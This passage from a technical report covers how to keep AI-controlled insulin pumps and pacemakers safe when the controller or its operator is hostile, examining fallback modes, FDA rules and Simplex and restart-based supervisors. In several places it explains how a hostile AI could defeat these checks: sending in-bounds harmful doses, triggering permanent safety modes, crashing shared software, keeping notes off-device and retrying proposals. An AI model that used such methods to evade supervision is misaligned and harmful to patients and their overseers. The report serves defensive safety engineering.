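A wrong limit is much more serious when it is fixed in the hardware, because correcting it means surgery to replace the implant. A ceiling of 153 beats a minute, for example, might suit a sedentary 80-year-old but hold back a teenager during hard exercise. A fixed limit should therefore exclude only settings that no patient would ever need, so the controller could still do a lot of harm within it.

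A designer can narrow the range left to the controller by setting a tighter personal limit inside the fixed one. The device would store the personal limit in memory that the controller can't write to, and would accept changes only while someone holds a short-range programmer against the body. Correcting the limit would then take a clinic visit but not surgery. This works only if the programmer itself is outside the controller's reach. If the programmer took its instructions from the operator's cloud service, the operator could change the limit whenever a nurse held the programmer in place.

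Some treatments need the range that an interlock blocks. Requiring a clinician's presence is reasonable for the test that Baker and Ternes describe, since the clinician is there anyway. But implanted defibrillators also treat patients with rapid bursts of pacing, which they must deliver automatically, often while the patient is asleep or alone. An absolute ban on fast pacing would disable that treatment.

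The hardware could instead limit how much fast pacing the device delivers. Baker and Ternes mention that pacing pulses, instead of the clock, could drive their counters, which would cap the number of fast pulses in a burst. A designer could add a minimum rest that software can't shorten, so that the controller couldn't deliver bursts back to back. The cap would have to be high and the rest short, because a patient whose dangerous rhythm continues after the first few bursts may need another one quickly.

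## Keeping therapy going when the controller is cut off or overruled

Hardware limits work by blocking a treatment, such as a dose or a burst of pacing. The patient still needs treatment afterward, and it has to come from somewhere other than the controller.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it becomes harmless by stopping, and fail-operational if it keeps performing its essential function after a fault. The FL-100 headset can be fail-safe, because a patient who misses one session of brain stimulation is unlikely to be in immediate danger. A pacemaker has to be fail-operational if the patient's heart doesn't beat reliably without it.

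Many devices fall between these two, and the deciding factor is time. A device can safely stop only if:

time to notice + time to restore treatment < time until harm

A patient who depends on a pacemaker can be harmed within seconds if pacing stops. A person with type 1 diabetes has hours after an insulin pump stops, but if it stops overnight, those hours may pass before anyone notices.

A device's official classification doesn't settle whether its shutdown could threaten a patient's life. FDA's *Product Classification* entry for ACE insulin pumps lists them as not sustaining or supporting life, but FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024) warns that a pump shutdown can become life-threatening.

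### What the ACE pump rule covers

The US rule for ACE pumps, 21 CFR 880.5730, is unusual in requiring a device to cope without its controller. Four of its provisions, from the order that FDA published in 2022, matter most here:

| Paragraph | Requirement | Where it helps | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b)(3)(i) | Secure authentication when the pump pairs with another device | A stranger's equipment posing as the controller | A controller that an outsider has taken over, which is still validly paired |
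| (b)(3)(iv) | Safe operation when the pump receives data outside the specified bounds | Garbled messages and gross errors | Harmful commands inside the bounds |
| (b)(4) | Safe therapy when the connection drops and when it returns | Outages, and an operator that withdraws its service | A controller that stays connected |
| (b)(5) | A stored record of deliveries, commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and connections | Investigating any of the adversaries afterwards | Harm that happens before anyone reads the record |

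Paragraph (b)(4) is the most important one for the patient. It requires the pump to maintain safe therapy during an outage, for example by returning to a pre-programmed delivery rate. The manufacturer must also show by testing that the pump properly handles any important event during the outage, such as a blocked tube.

The rule doesn't address a controller that stays connected and sends harmful commands within bounds. If a pump accepts boluses of up to 10 units and the controller orders 6 for someone who needs none, the pump can meet all four requirements while it delivers an overdose. A controller that orders no insulin all night but answers every message from the pump never triggers the fallback. The rule largely leaves the manufacturer to choose limits that could catch such behaviour.

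Another provision, (b)(3)(iii), requires the pump to share its battery level, reservoir level and error conditions with the controller. A dosing algorithm needs this information, but a hostile one could use it to work out when the pump is least able to protect the patient. The designer could reasonably have the pump report the condition of its safety limits to the patient rather than to the controller.

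### FDA's guidance on fallback modes

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers a wider range of devices, including ventilators, anaesthesia machines and automated insulin systems. It is guidance, so manufacturers may take another approach. Parts of it can apply to pacemakers and nerve stimulators, though FDA notes that implants raise further questions that the guidance does not cover.

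The guidance defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally. If a sensor comes loose, for example, a drug pump could alert the user and continue at a predetermined rate. Its display should then show why the mode changed, how to fix the problem, how much drug the patient has received, and the patient's recent vital signs. The fallback mode must not hinder a person who wants to take over.

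Some fallback modes rely on a person to act. FDA recommends that manufacturers allow for that person's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and test whether users can do what the design requires. This is probably the most valuable part of the guidance for an assessor, because a fallback that needs a nurse to respond within two minutes won't work on a ward where nurses take ten.

The definition depends on the device detecting a fault, and a stream of valid but harmful commands may not look like one. FDA comes closer to the problem when it suggests warning the user if delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without achieving its goal. A similar warning after repeated doses had no effect might have helped the simulated girl whose insulin was leaking away while the AI agent kept ordering more.

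### Choosing the fallback settings

The fallback settings have to be stored in the device, because a pump that has lost its connection can't download them. The controller also must not be able to change them, because a controller that can edit the stored basal programme still determines the patient's treatment after the pump has cut it off.

Settings can go out of date without anyone noticing. Someone whose pump has run in automated mode for two years may not have looked at the basal programme in that time. An outdated rate is safer too low than too high. Suppose a person needs 1 unit of insulin an hour, each unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL, and they go to bed at 120. Ignoring delays and the body's own responses, a fallback rate 20% too low leaves them 1.6 units short over eight hours, and they wake at about 200. A rate 20% too high takes them down to 40, which is a medical emergency.

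A slightly low rate is therefore a sensible default, provided that an alarm sounds and the patient can give extra insulin by hand. The pump should also account for insulin it has recently delivered. If the controller gave a large dose just before the pump cut it off, the fallback may need to start with a pause in delivery.

### Who may start fallback, and who may end it

The pump, the patient and the clinician should each be able to start fallback independently. A separate safety controller could also start it automatically. Letting the main controller request fallback does little harm, and it may be the first to detect its own fault, but it must not be able to prevent fallback.

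It is harder to decide whether the operator should be able to trigger the fallback. An operator that discovers a compromised controller would want to put every pump into fallback at once, but a hostile operator could misuse the same power. The risk depends on how well the fallback treats patients. If it provides decent treatment for several days, a false alarm only worsens glucose control somewhat, and the designer can let many people trigger it. Anyone able to trigger a poor fallback could use it to harm patients.

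After an ordinary lost connection, the pump should probably return to automatic control without asking the patient. Phones often go out of range, and patients would soon tire of approving every reconnection. If the pump cut the controller off because of the commands it sent, a person should have to approve reconnecting it. Otherwise the controller could send bad commands, wait for the fallback to end and send more.

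Reconnecting can be dangerous even when nobody intends harm. Suppose the controller orders 4 units of insulin, and the connection drops after the pump delivers them but before it confirms. If the controller treats the command as failed and repeats it, the patient gets 8 units. The controller should check the pump's delivery record before repeating a command, and the pump should recognise repeated commands. That record won't include insulin the patient injected during the outage, so FDA recommends that a device ask the user about manual treatment before automatic control resumes.

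### When fallback happens repeatedly

Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers have a fallback called Safety Mode, which uses minimal hardware and operates independently of the main components. This is good design. According to Boston Scientific, three resets within about 48 hours put the device into Safety Mode permanently. It then paces at a fixed 72.5 beats a minute with settings nobody can change. The switch is permanent because a pacemaker that keeps resetting may have a serious fault.

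In some of these pacemakers, however, a manufacturing problem left the battery unable to power the system properly, which could trigger Safety Mode. FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific and Potential Need for Early Device* (2024) reported that some pacemakers in Safety Mode couldn't properly regulate the heart's rhythm and rate. The Heart Rhythm Alliance warned that patients who depend on their pacemaker would be at risk of collapse and of asystole, in which the heart stops beating. The only way out of Safety Mode was surgery to replace the device.

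By 18 March 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem, according to FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*. The notice doesn't separate harm caused by Safety Mode from harm caused by, for example, early replacement surgery. An August 2025 update was meant to keep pacemakers out of Safety Mode in daily life by turning off a wireless link when the battery deteriorated. But it could misread its battery test when a magnet was nearby, and it turned off the link unnecessarily in some patients. A second update corrected this in March 2026.

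A fallback needs testing under the faults that will trigger it, including a weak battery. The designer should also check whether the controller can cause the events that the device counts before entering a permanent mode. If so, the controller could force the device into that mode without sending any harmful treatment commands. For a pump, it would be better to lock out the controller after repeated problems but let a clinician keep adjusting the fallback.

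Repeated contact from an app can interrupt therapy even if the pump never changes mode. In 2024, a version of Tandem's iPhone app for its t:slim X2 insulin pump kept crashing and restarting. The extra Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery until it shut down and stopped delivering insulin. By 15 April 2024, FDA had recorded 224 injuries and no deaths. Tandem released a corrected version in March, but some users still had the problem, and it released another fix in August.

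FDA created the alternate controller enabled (ACE) category for the t:slim X2 pump. Each restart of the app may have been harmless by itself, but together the restarts drained the pump's battery. A stored basal rate couldn't help the affected patients, because the pump needs the same battery to deliver it. A pump should therefore limit the energy it spends on communication and stop answering the controller before its charge falls below what it needs to treat the patient.

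### The Elekta outage

The ransomware attack on Elekta's cloud service in April 2021 illustrates the danger of depending on a remote system. Chase and colleagues' figure of over 170 affected facilities is probably too high. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Cyber attack disrupts cancer care* (2021), an Elekta spokesman said that about 42 US sites had lost service and that only some of the company's 170 US customers were affected. *Cyberattacks on radiation oncology facilities*, from ASTRO, the US professional society for radiotherapy, also gives a figure of more than 40.

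Kevin Fu, then the FDA's acting director of medical device cybersecurity, explained in the University of Michigan's *How worried should we be about the rise in hospital ransomware attacks?* (2022) that Elekta, not the attackers, directly caused the outage by taking its infected cloud offline. Taking an infected office email system offline is standard practice, but hospitals needed this cloud to deliver radiotherapy.

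*Are you ready for a cyberattack?* (Pinkham, Sala and colleagues, 2021) describes a radiotherapy department that treated about 260 patients a day at six sites. In a cyberattack, the department lost its cloud-based record-and-verify system, which stores each patient's prescription, checks the machine's settings against it and logs the dose. The department stopped all treatment, even though the attack didn't touch its radiotherapy machines, its planning software or the hospital network.

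Two days later, staff began moving some patients to another hospital and treating others from plans loaded directly onto the machines, using paper checklists instead of the automatic checks. On the fifth day, when Elekta had promised to restore the service, it said it would need at least another week. The department built its own server instead, and all its machines were running on it by day 20. The last patient finished treatment under the temporary arrangements on day 57. Most patients waited at least two extra days, and some more than two weeks. Tumours can grow faster when patients miss sessions, as *Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool* explains.

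A radiotherapy machine is fail-safe during a session, since switching off the beam protects the patient. But it has to be closer to fail-operational over a six-week course of treatment, a requirement that a designer would miss by considering only the session.

The department also had to work out how much radiation each patient had already received, using doctors' notes and a staff spreadsheet. Elekta later supplied records that were current to within three minutes of the attack, but staff had needed them on the first day. At another hospital, data lost in a separate attack in 2020 led to three patients receiving one session too many or too few. A fallback therefore needs a local copy of the patient's recent treatment records as well as the settings.

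Chase and colleagues suggest storing data locally so that a device can work without the cloud. They also suggest running the service in several regions, which protects against the loss of a data centre but not against an operator that shuts down everything. If an AI controller turned out to be compromised and the devices had no good fallback, its operator would have to choose, as Elekta did, between leaving the system running and stopping everyone's treatment.

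### Stopping a device by hand

Suspending an insulin pump is the simplest way to overrule its controller. This prevents further doses but can't remove insulin already in the body, and a patient who suspends the pump because of too much insulin and forgets to restart it can end up with dangerously little. A better pump would have two separate controls, one that stops all delivery and one that disconnects the controller and starts the stored basal rate. Both should be on the pump, because a stop button in the controller's phone app works only if the controller acts on it. As a last resort, a patient can take off a body-worn pump, but not an implant.

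Pacemakers have a magnet response. Holding a strong magnet over the chest typically makes a pacemaker pace at a fixed rate, whatever it senses from the heart. On an implanted defibrillator, a magnet usually suspends shocks. A rescuer needs no password, network connection or special equipment from the manufacturer.

The response to a magnet varies between models, so a rescuer can't be sure what a magnet will do. Accolade pacemakers don't respond to one in Safety Mode, their fallback, so rescuers lose that option. If the magnet only sends a signal to the main software, anyone who can change that software can also disable the response. An assessor should find out whether the magnet acts through a separate circuit and which settings can turn the response off.

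### Letting rescuers in without letting everyone in

An unconscious patient can't give an emergency doctor a password, so an implant that requires strong proof of identity may keep the doctor out. An implant that allows access to any rescuer also allows access to anyone pretending to be one. *Balancing Security and Safety* (James, Schmitt and colleagues) reviews five kinds of solution. The last column of the table adds the case in which the controller or its operator is the adversary.

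| Proposal | How a rescuer gets access | Weakness in an emergency | If the controller or operator is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical proximity | Holds a magnet or short-range device near the implant | Anyone close enough can do the same | Still works if the circuit is independent |
| "Break-glass" credential | Enters an emergency code, often with extra logging | People forget rarely used codes, and codes can leak over an implant's long life | The operator may know the codes or cancel them |
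| External mediator | Connects through a separate unit that checks who they are | The unit may be missing, broken or wrongly set up | Depends on who runs the unit |
| Manufacturer approval | Asks the manufacturer to unlock the implant | Delay, and the need for a connection | The manufacturer can refuse |
| Context | Relies on the implant to recognise an emergency from its location or the patient's body | The signals are often unclear in an emergency | A controller that supplies the signals can falsify them |

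Some researchers have proposed using the patient's heartbeat as a key. A rescuer's equipment and the implant measure the heartbeat at the same time and derive the same secret from it. This can prove that the rescuer is with the patient, but it offers much less protection against a controller that already receives the heart signal.

James and colleagues conclude that no mechanism can maximize security, safety and accountability at once. They base this partly on research from other areas of healthcare, because few studies have examined how people use implants in emergencies. How severely these goals conflict depends on what emergency access allows. Rescuers rarely need to reprogram everything. If anyone within reach can put an insulin pump into a good fallback mode, but only an authenticated clinician can change its settings, a malicious stranger can do little more than worsen the patient's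 glucose control for a while.

This works less well for an implanted defibrillator, because suspending its shocks can kill a patient who needs one. The designer can reduce this risk by re-enabling shocks as soon as the magnet moves away, but can't eliminate it.

Physical access is the most useful of the five against an untrusted operator because it can work without the operator's cooperation. Its main weakness is that anyone nearby can use it. This is easier to accept for this threat because a stranger has to approach patients one at a time, while an operator can reach all of them at once.

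### Readings the controller hasn't filtered

These overrides help only if someone knows that one is needed. Suppose a patient's glucose is 55 mg/dL, but the controller's app displays 115. The patient goes to bed without pressing the pump's stop button. To know when to overrule the controller, the patient needs a reading that didn't pass through it, such as a fingerstick test or a display that receives data directly from the sensor. A doctor can check a pacemaker by feeling the patient's pulse or recording the heart's electrical activity with separate equipment.

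Accurate readings may not reveal that a patient is getting worse. FDA warns that a closed-loop device can hide the decline by holding a vital sign steady. For example, if a pump keeps raising the dose of a drug to maintain blood pressure, the pressure alarm may never sound. Staff also need to see the rising dose, and that figure should come from the pump's own measurements.

An implant should also alert the patient directly when it switches to its fallback mode, for example by vibrating. According to FDA, Safety Mode can be detected only at a clinic visit or through Boston Scientific's remote monitoring. If an operator were the adversary, a remote warning that the implant had rejected the operator's commands would have to pass through the operator's own servers, where it could be blocked.

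People can also lose the ability to take over. FDA lists complacency and fading skills among the risks of automation, and a patient who has left dosing to an algorithm for five years may no longer remember how to calculate a bolus. Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiotherapy departments rehearse every year for the loss of their systems. Patients could similarly spend a day on the stored basal programme with a clinician available, which would also show whether its settings still suit them.

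## Supervising the AI with a simpler controller

An automatic supervisor can overrule the AI at every control cycle, whereas a person can do so only while awake and paying attention. The supervisor can also be much simpler than the AI because it has less to achieve. An AI might try to keep a patient's glucose steady through meals, exercise and illness, while the supervisor only has to keep the patient out of danger until someone deals with the problem.

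### How the Simplex architecture works

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Researchers developed it in the 1990s so that they could try out new controllers on dangerous equipment without first proving the new software correct. It has three parts:

- The main controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. Here it is the AI.
- The safety controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, and its only job is to keep the system safe.
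- The decision unit chooses which of the two drives the actuator.

In each cycle, the main controller proposes a command, and the decision unit calculates where that command could take the system. If the safety controller could still rescue the system from there, the command goes to the actuator. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over until the system is well away from danger.

A state is admissible if it breaks no safety constraint. It is recoverable if the safety controller, starting from that state, can keep the system in admissible states from then on. A car travelling at 100 km/h toward a wall one metre away is in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable, because the car can't brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that the set of recoverable states has to allow for the system's inertia.

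The decision unit must act before the system leaves the recoverable set, but it checks only once per cycle. A common solution is to add a margin equal to the maximum rate of change multiplied by the cycle length. If glucose could fall by at most 3 mg/dL a minute and the unit checked every five minutes, the margin would be 15 mg/dL.

Unlike a fixed cap, which limits the size of a command, Simplex checks whether the system could still be returned to safety after the command is carried out. It also provides treatment when it rejects the AI's command. In the DiabAgent simulations, by contrast, the language model's temporary basal rate overrode the conventional controller.

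Simplex protects only against dangers that its designers thought to include. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Stuxnet, malware that damaged industrial motors by running them far too fast and then far too slowly. A decision unit that didn't monitor motor speed would have allowed this. Similarly, a unit that only kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL would let a controller hold a patient at 175 for years, which is much worse for long-term health than good control.

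### Giving the supervisor its own hardware

In early Simplex designs, the main controller, safety controller and decision unit were programs that shared a processor and an operating system. This protects against mistakes in the main controller's logic, but *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) points out that it gives no guarantee if the shared software fails. The safety controller and decision unit have to run in every cycle, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that an operating system fault can crash either one.

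A hostile controller could exploit the same weakness deliberately. If it could stop the decision unit from running or overwrite its program, it wouldn't have to get a harmful command past the unit. Recent AI models are good enough at breaking into computers that a shared operating system is a weak barrier.

A 2009 design called System-Level Simplex moved the safety controller and decision unit to separate hardware. Mohan and colleagues built on it in S3A, the Secure System Simplex Architecture. Their test system balanced a rod upright on a moving cart, with 50 control cycles a second. The main controller ran on an ordinary computer, while the safety controller and decision unit ran on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. The FPGA read the sensors and drove the motor, so an attacker who took over the computer could only propose commands.

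S3A also checked how long the control program ran. A normal cycle took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds, and the FPGA raised an alarm if the time fell outside a slightly wider range. It could detect added code within 5.7 microseconds, compared with about 100 milliseconds when it monitored only the rod and cart.

This timing check would be much less useful against a hostile AI. It detects an intruder's code because that code changes the running time, but an AI can order a harmful dose using the same program and the same running time as a helpful one. Mohan and colleagues also assume that trusted engineers update the system rarely and never remotely, which isn't true of a pump that receives updates over the air. The check on the physical state is more valuable here because it doesn't depend on how the main controller produced its command.

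In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put the neural network and the safety controller on one chip to save space and power. They separated the two with a hypervisor, a small program that divides a chip's processors and memory between systems. The safety controller's side also handled the sensors and actuators. They tested the design on a pendulum and a small rover.

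A hypervisor separates the AI from the controller more strongly than a shared operating system does, but both still depend on it. Jagtap and colleagues warn that on most commercial multicore chips, a fault in a highly privileged core can disrupt the whole chip's power and clock settings, and that full isolation requires two separate boards. An assessor should find out whether the operator can update the hypervisor, because anyone who can replace it can remove the barrier.

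### Restarting before harm is possible

*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a different approach that needs only one main processor and doesn't have to detect an attack. It relies on two facts: restarting a computer from read-only memory removes anything an intruder has added, and most physical systems take time to reach a dangerous state, even under the worst possible commands.

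The root of trust, a small isolated component that the other protections depend on, is a hardware timer connected to the computer's restart pin. The protection works in a cycle:

1. The timer restarts the computer, which loads its software from read-only memory.
2. The computer keeps all its external connections off, apart from sensors and actuators, while the safety controller runs the plant.
3. The computer calculates how long it could leave a fully hostile controller in charge, and sends the timer a restart time within that period. The timer accepts only one setting per restart.
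4. The computer turns its connections back on, and the main controller takes over until the next restart.

If the plant is too close to danger for any restart time to be safe, the computer stays disconnected and the safety controller keeps control until the plant has moved far enough away.

A restart time is safe if it meets three conditions. Let *x* be the plant's current state, δ the time until the restart, *Tr* the time the reboot takes and *Tα* the time allowed for recovery. S is the set of admissible states and R the set of recoverable ones. Reach[≤ *t*](*x*, C) is the set of states the plant could pass through up to time *t* under controller C, and Reach[= *t*](*x*, C) is the set of states it could be in at exactly time *t*. U is the untrusted controller, which may send any command, and SC is the safety controller.

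- The untrusted controller can't make the plant inadmissible before the reboot finishes: Reach[≤ δ + *Tr*](*x*, U) ⊆ S
- From wherever the plant is by then, the safety controller keeps it admissible during recovery: Reach[≤ *Tα*](Reach[= δ + *Tr*](*x*, U), SC) ⊆ S
- At the end of that time, the plant is in a recoverable state: Reach[= *Tα*](Reach[= δ + *Tr*](*x*, U), SC) ⊆ R

The reboot counts as time under hostile control because the actuators keep following the last command they received.

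Suppose a store room is 5 °C below its maximum temperature and its heater can warm it by at most 0.5 °C a minute. The heater stays hot for a while after the safety controller switches it off, so the designer reserves 1 °C for recovery. The computer takes one minute to reboot.

latest restart = (5 − 1) ÷ 0.5 − 1 = 7 minutes

If the restart begins after seven minutes, the room has warmed by 3.5 °C. The heater stays on during the reboot and adds another 0.5 °C. The safety controller then switches it off, and the leftover heat warms the room by at most the remaining 1 °C. If the room had started only 2 °C below its limit, the restart would have to begin within one minute. At 1.5 °C below, it would have to begin immediately, so the safety controller would keep control until the room cooled.

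Abdi and colleagues tried the method on a fast system and a slow one:

| | Laboratory helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Physical system | Real | Simulated |
| Safety requirement | The fans must not hit the surface below | The room must stay between 20 and 30 °C |
| Longest safe time before a restart | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds, or about 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Reboot time | 0.39 seconds | 10 seconds (assumed) |
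| Calculated share of time available to the main controller | 64.3% | 99.9% |

They ran three attacks on the helicopter. One stopped the main control program, one falsified sensor readings inside the computer, and the harshest switched off the fans as soon as the isolated period ended. The helicopter never hit the surface, though under the harshest attack it made no progress along its route. In the warehouse test, the attacker turned on both heaters when it was 45 °C outside and 25 °C in the room. The computer restarted before the temperature there passed 30 °C, and the safety controller then cooled the room.

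These were only a few attacks, all designed by the researchers. The mathematical proof is stronger evidence because it covers every possible sequence of commands, but it depends on an accurate model of the plant and on several assumptions about the adversary.

### When the AI is part of the stored software

Three of those assumptions are especially important here: the stored software contains nothing malicious, the sensor readings are trustworthy, and attacks arrive only through external interfaces such as a network connection. These are reasonable for many outside attackers, but an AI controller could violate all three.

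If the AI is part of the stored software, every restart loads a fresh copy of the adversary, which can start causing harm without a network connection. Abdi and colleagues recommend randomising how the software runs after each restart, which makes it harder for an intruder to repeat a successful attack. This doesn't help against an AI that the computer is set up to run.

However, the restart can still protect the plant even if the stored software contains a hostile AI. The proof assumes that the main controller is fully hostile from the moment it takes over, and the harshest helicopter attack tested that case. The proof therefore still holds, provided the AI can't run or interfere during the isolated period. The safety controller and the program that calculates the restart time must both be uncompromised.

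This condition fails if a hostile operator supplies all the stored software. The operator could replace the safety controller or set the next restart for ten years later. Abdi and colleagues don't describe a maximum delay that the timer itself enforces.

The designer could keep the start-up code, safety controller and restart calculation in separate memory that neither the AI nor its supplier can write to, and load the AI last. The timer could also have a fixed maximum delay built into its hardware, which would prevent a false calculation from postponing the restart indefinitely. The calculation would still be needed, because seven minutes is too long for a store room already close to its limit.

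The device should also lock the AI out if the safety controller has to rescue the system several times in a row. The same rule should apply to any other fallback that bad commands trigger. A restart also clears the AI's working memory, which makes a long-term plan harder to carry out, but the AI could recover its notes if it stores them on the operator's servers.

If the AI is the main threat, a decision unit on separate hardware is the better choice. It can reject a harmful command before the actuator carries it out, and it doesn't depend on the AI's software being uncompromised.

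Both approaches still need trustworthy sensors. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) compares at least ten designs, including Simplex, S3A and restart-based protection, and also assumes that nobody can falsify readings at the sensor. A restart can remove false readings created inside the computer, but it can't correct readings that were already false when they arrived.

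The isolated period is harder to arrange for an insulin system, because many glucose sensors send their readings by Bluetooth. The pump would have to leave that link open or work without new readings.

Because copies of a model share its flaws, the safety controller shouldn't be a second copy of the AI or a smaller model trained to imitate it.

### Applying this to the body

A supervisor can learn most of what it needs to know about a store room from a thermometer, but it learns much less about a patient from a glucose sensor, because insulin keeps acting for hours after the pump delivers it. Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL and the pump has just delivered 2 units too many, each of which lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. The reading is admissible, but without food or other treatment the patient's glucose will fall towards 20 mg/dL. A pump that delivers only insulin cannot prevent this,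 so the decision unit has to consider active insulin as well as glucose.

*Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult this is to guarantee. Its basic model tracks glucose, the insulin in the blood and that insulin's delayed effect on glucose, but a sensor can measure only glucose. With the average values used in the paper, the delayed effect takes about 28 minutes to halve once the extra insulin has left the blood. The model omits the time insulin takes to travel from under the skin into the blood, so the real delay is longer.

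Singh and colleagues assume that each patient's physiology lies within known ranges, rather than trying to measure it, and that the effect of meals stays below a maximum. They prove that a simple controller keeps glucose within chosen bounds for every patient in those ranges, provided six conditions hold. One condition is that when the pump stops, the body's own processes can overcome the effect of the remaining insulin. Another is that insulin clears quickly enough, because a pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

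Such a formula could work well as the safety controller, since it is short and needs little computing power. But the proof also requires the patient's glucose and estimated insulin levels to start within set bounds, and a large bolus from a hostile AI may already have pushed them outside. The decision unit has to block that bolus before it is delivered, because the proof doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

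Slow drug action also makes restart-based protection less useful. A hostile controller could order a harmful dose within seconds of a restart, even though glucose may take an hour to reach a dangerous level. A hardware limit on the delivery rate can help by making the dose take longer to deliver. If a patient could safely receive one extra unit, and the limit allowed at most 2 units an hour above what they need, a harmful dose would take at least 30 minutes to deliver, and the pump could restart before then.

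Pacemakers leave far less time for recovery than helicopters, since a 0.39-second reboot like the one in the helicopter test would take up much of the interval between two heartbeats. In *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2017) instead propose placing a simple enforcer between the pacemaker and the heart. It applies a few "life or death" rules, such as a minimum and maximum time between beats of the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. If the pacemaker's output breaks a rule, the enforcer corrects it in the same cycle.

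Pinisetty and colleagues argue that verifying a pacemaker in advance is very hard because the heart changes unpredictably. They cite a study in which an automated checking tool could handle a simulated network of at most 16 heart cells. An enforcer avoids much of this difficulty by checking each beat as it happens. In *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019), Pearce, Kuo and colleagues built an enforcer as a custom circuit for individual patients and verified it mathematically. They report that it added very little delay or power use, which makes the approach promising for implants.

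For the brain, it is much less clear which states are recoverable. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (2025) describes the RNS System, an implanted brain stimulator that delivers at most five consecutive bouts of stimulation for each event it detects. This limit is sensible when nobody can calculate the risk of each bout, but a bout within the limit could still be unsafe. When the battery runs low, the implant suspends treatment, detection and measurement. A supervisor that used the same battery would need enough reserve energy to make that shutdown safe.

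A supervisor also uses power whenever it calculates which states the system could reach. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that calculating the safe region as the device runs takes more computing than checking one calculated in advance, but gives the main controller more freedom because the region can be less conservative. The paper combines the two approaches, and tests on physical equipment showed that the method needed extra safety margins because the model had left out some effects. An implant will probably need most of the calculation done in advance, even though its supervisor will then sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

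### Testing supervision on learned controllers

Runtime assurance refers to checks that keep a system safe while it operates. These checks are particularly useful for controllers that learn from data because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes, complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight methods for training controllers to respect safety limits. The controllers recommended insulin doses and meals to simulated patients. The researchers trained each controller on one patient and tested it on nine others from the same group. With seven of the methods, average time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower on the new patients. With one of these seven, it fell from 87.3% to 76.7%. The eighth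 method performed badly on all the patients.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, which predicts glucose up to two hours ahead for the controller's most likely recommendations and discourages those that look dangerous. It raised time in range by up to 14 points for simulated patients with type 2 diabetes who used pumps, and by up to 8 points for those with type 1. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse, because its large corrections pushed glucose too low and it then recommended food, which pushed glucose up again. A poorly designed safety controller can therefore harm patients even when the AI is working reasonably well.

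This is useful evidence about honest controllers treating unfamiliar patients but weak evidence about hostile ones, because the shield usually makes a dangerous recommendation less likely without ruling it out. The shield also pauses its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, to avoid overreacting to small errors, and accepts the controller's recommendations in that range. Kwon and colleagues found that the fixed rules sometimes did better when the underlying controller was very poor, which supports using a supervisor that can completely override an untrusted AI.

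Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out what a supervisor needs for its guarantee to hold with any main controller, including a hostile one or one swapped in while the system is running. The main controller must be able to reach the actuator only through the supervisor, and the fallback must have its own safety case. The supervisor must also determine the whole set of permitted actions without relying on any information from the main controller. LLM-T1D's comparison of the model's explanation with its dose would fail this last requirement.

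Determining the whole set matters because a controller can keep trying. Suppose a supervisor tests each proposal separately and wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of *k* dangerous proposals is:

P(at least one accepted) = 1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

If a supervisor has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each unsafe proposal, independently of the others, the chance that it approves at least one is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. The AI doesn't have to be hostile to make repeated proposals, since many AI systems routinely generate several options or try again after a rejection. If the supervisor fixes the set of permitted actions before it sees any proposals, further attempts give the AI no advantage.

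Small errors also add up over time. Wan and colleagues bound the total risk by summing the chance that the permitted set is unsafe over every decision, then adding the remaining risk in the design. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If the supervisor's error rate were one in 100,000 per decision, the bound for a year would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. To keep this part of the bound to about 0.1% a year, the error rate would have to be one in 100 million. Fixed rules can avoid random errors in the check itself, but the supervisor can still be wrong about the patient's condition.

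Wan and colleagues prove that no supervisor can fully overcome poor information about that condition. Suppose two conditions require different decisions. Let *a* be the chance that the supervisor permits something unsafe and *b* the chance that it fails to permit a useful action. Let *d* measure how well its information distinguishes the two conditions, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if it can always tell them apart. Then:

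*a* + *b* + *d* ≥ 1

A glucose reading of 250 mg/dL might mean that a patient needs insulin, or that the sensor is reading far too high. If the supervisor's information barely distinguishes these cases, with *d* at 0.2, then limiting dangerous doses to 1% of the cases where they are requested means withholding useful doses at least 79% of the time. A fingerstick test or a second, different sensor can lower that minimum by raising *d*, but a more sophisticated algorithm using the same information can't.

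## Dividing control over updates, keys and maintenance

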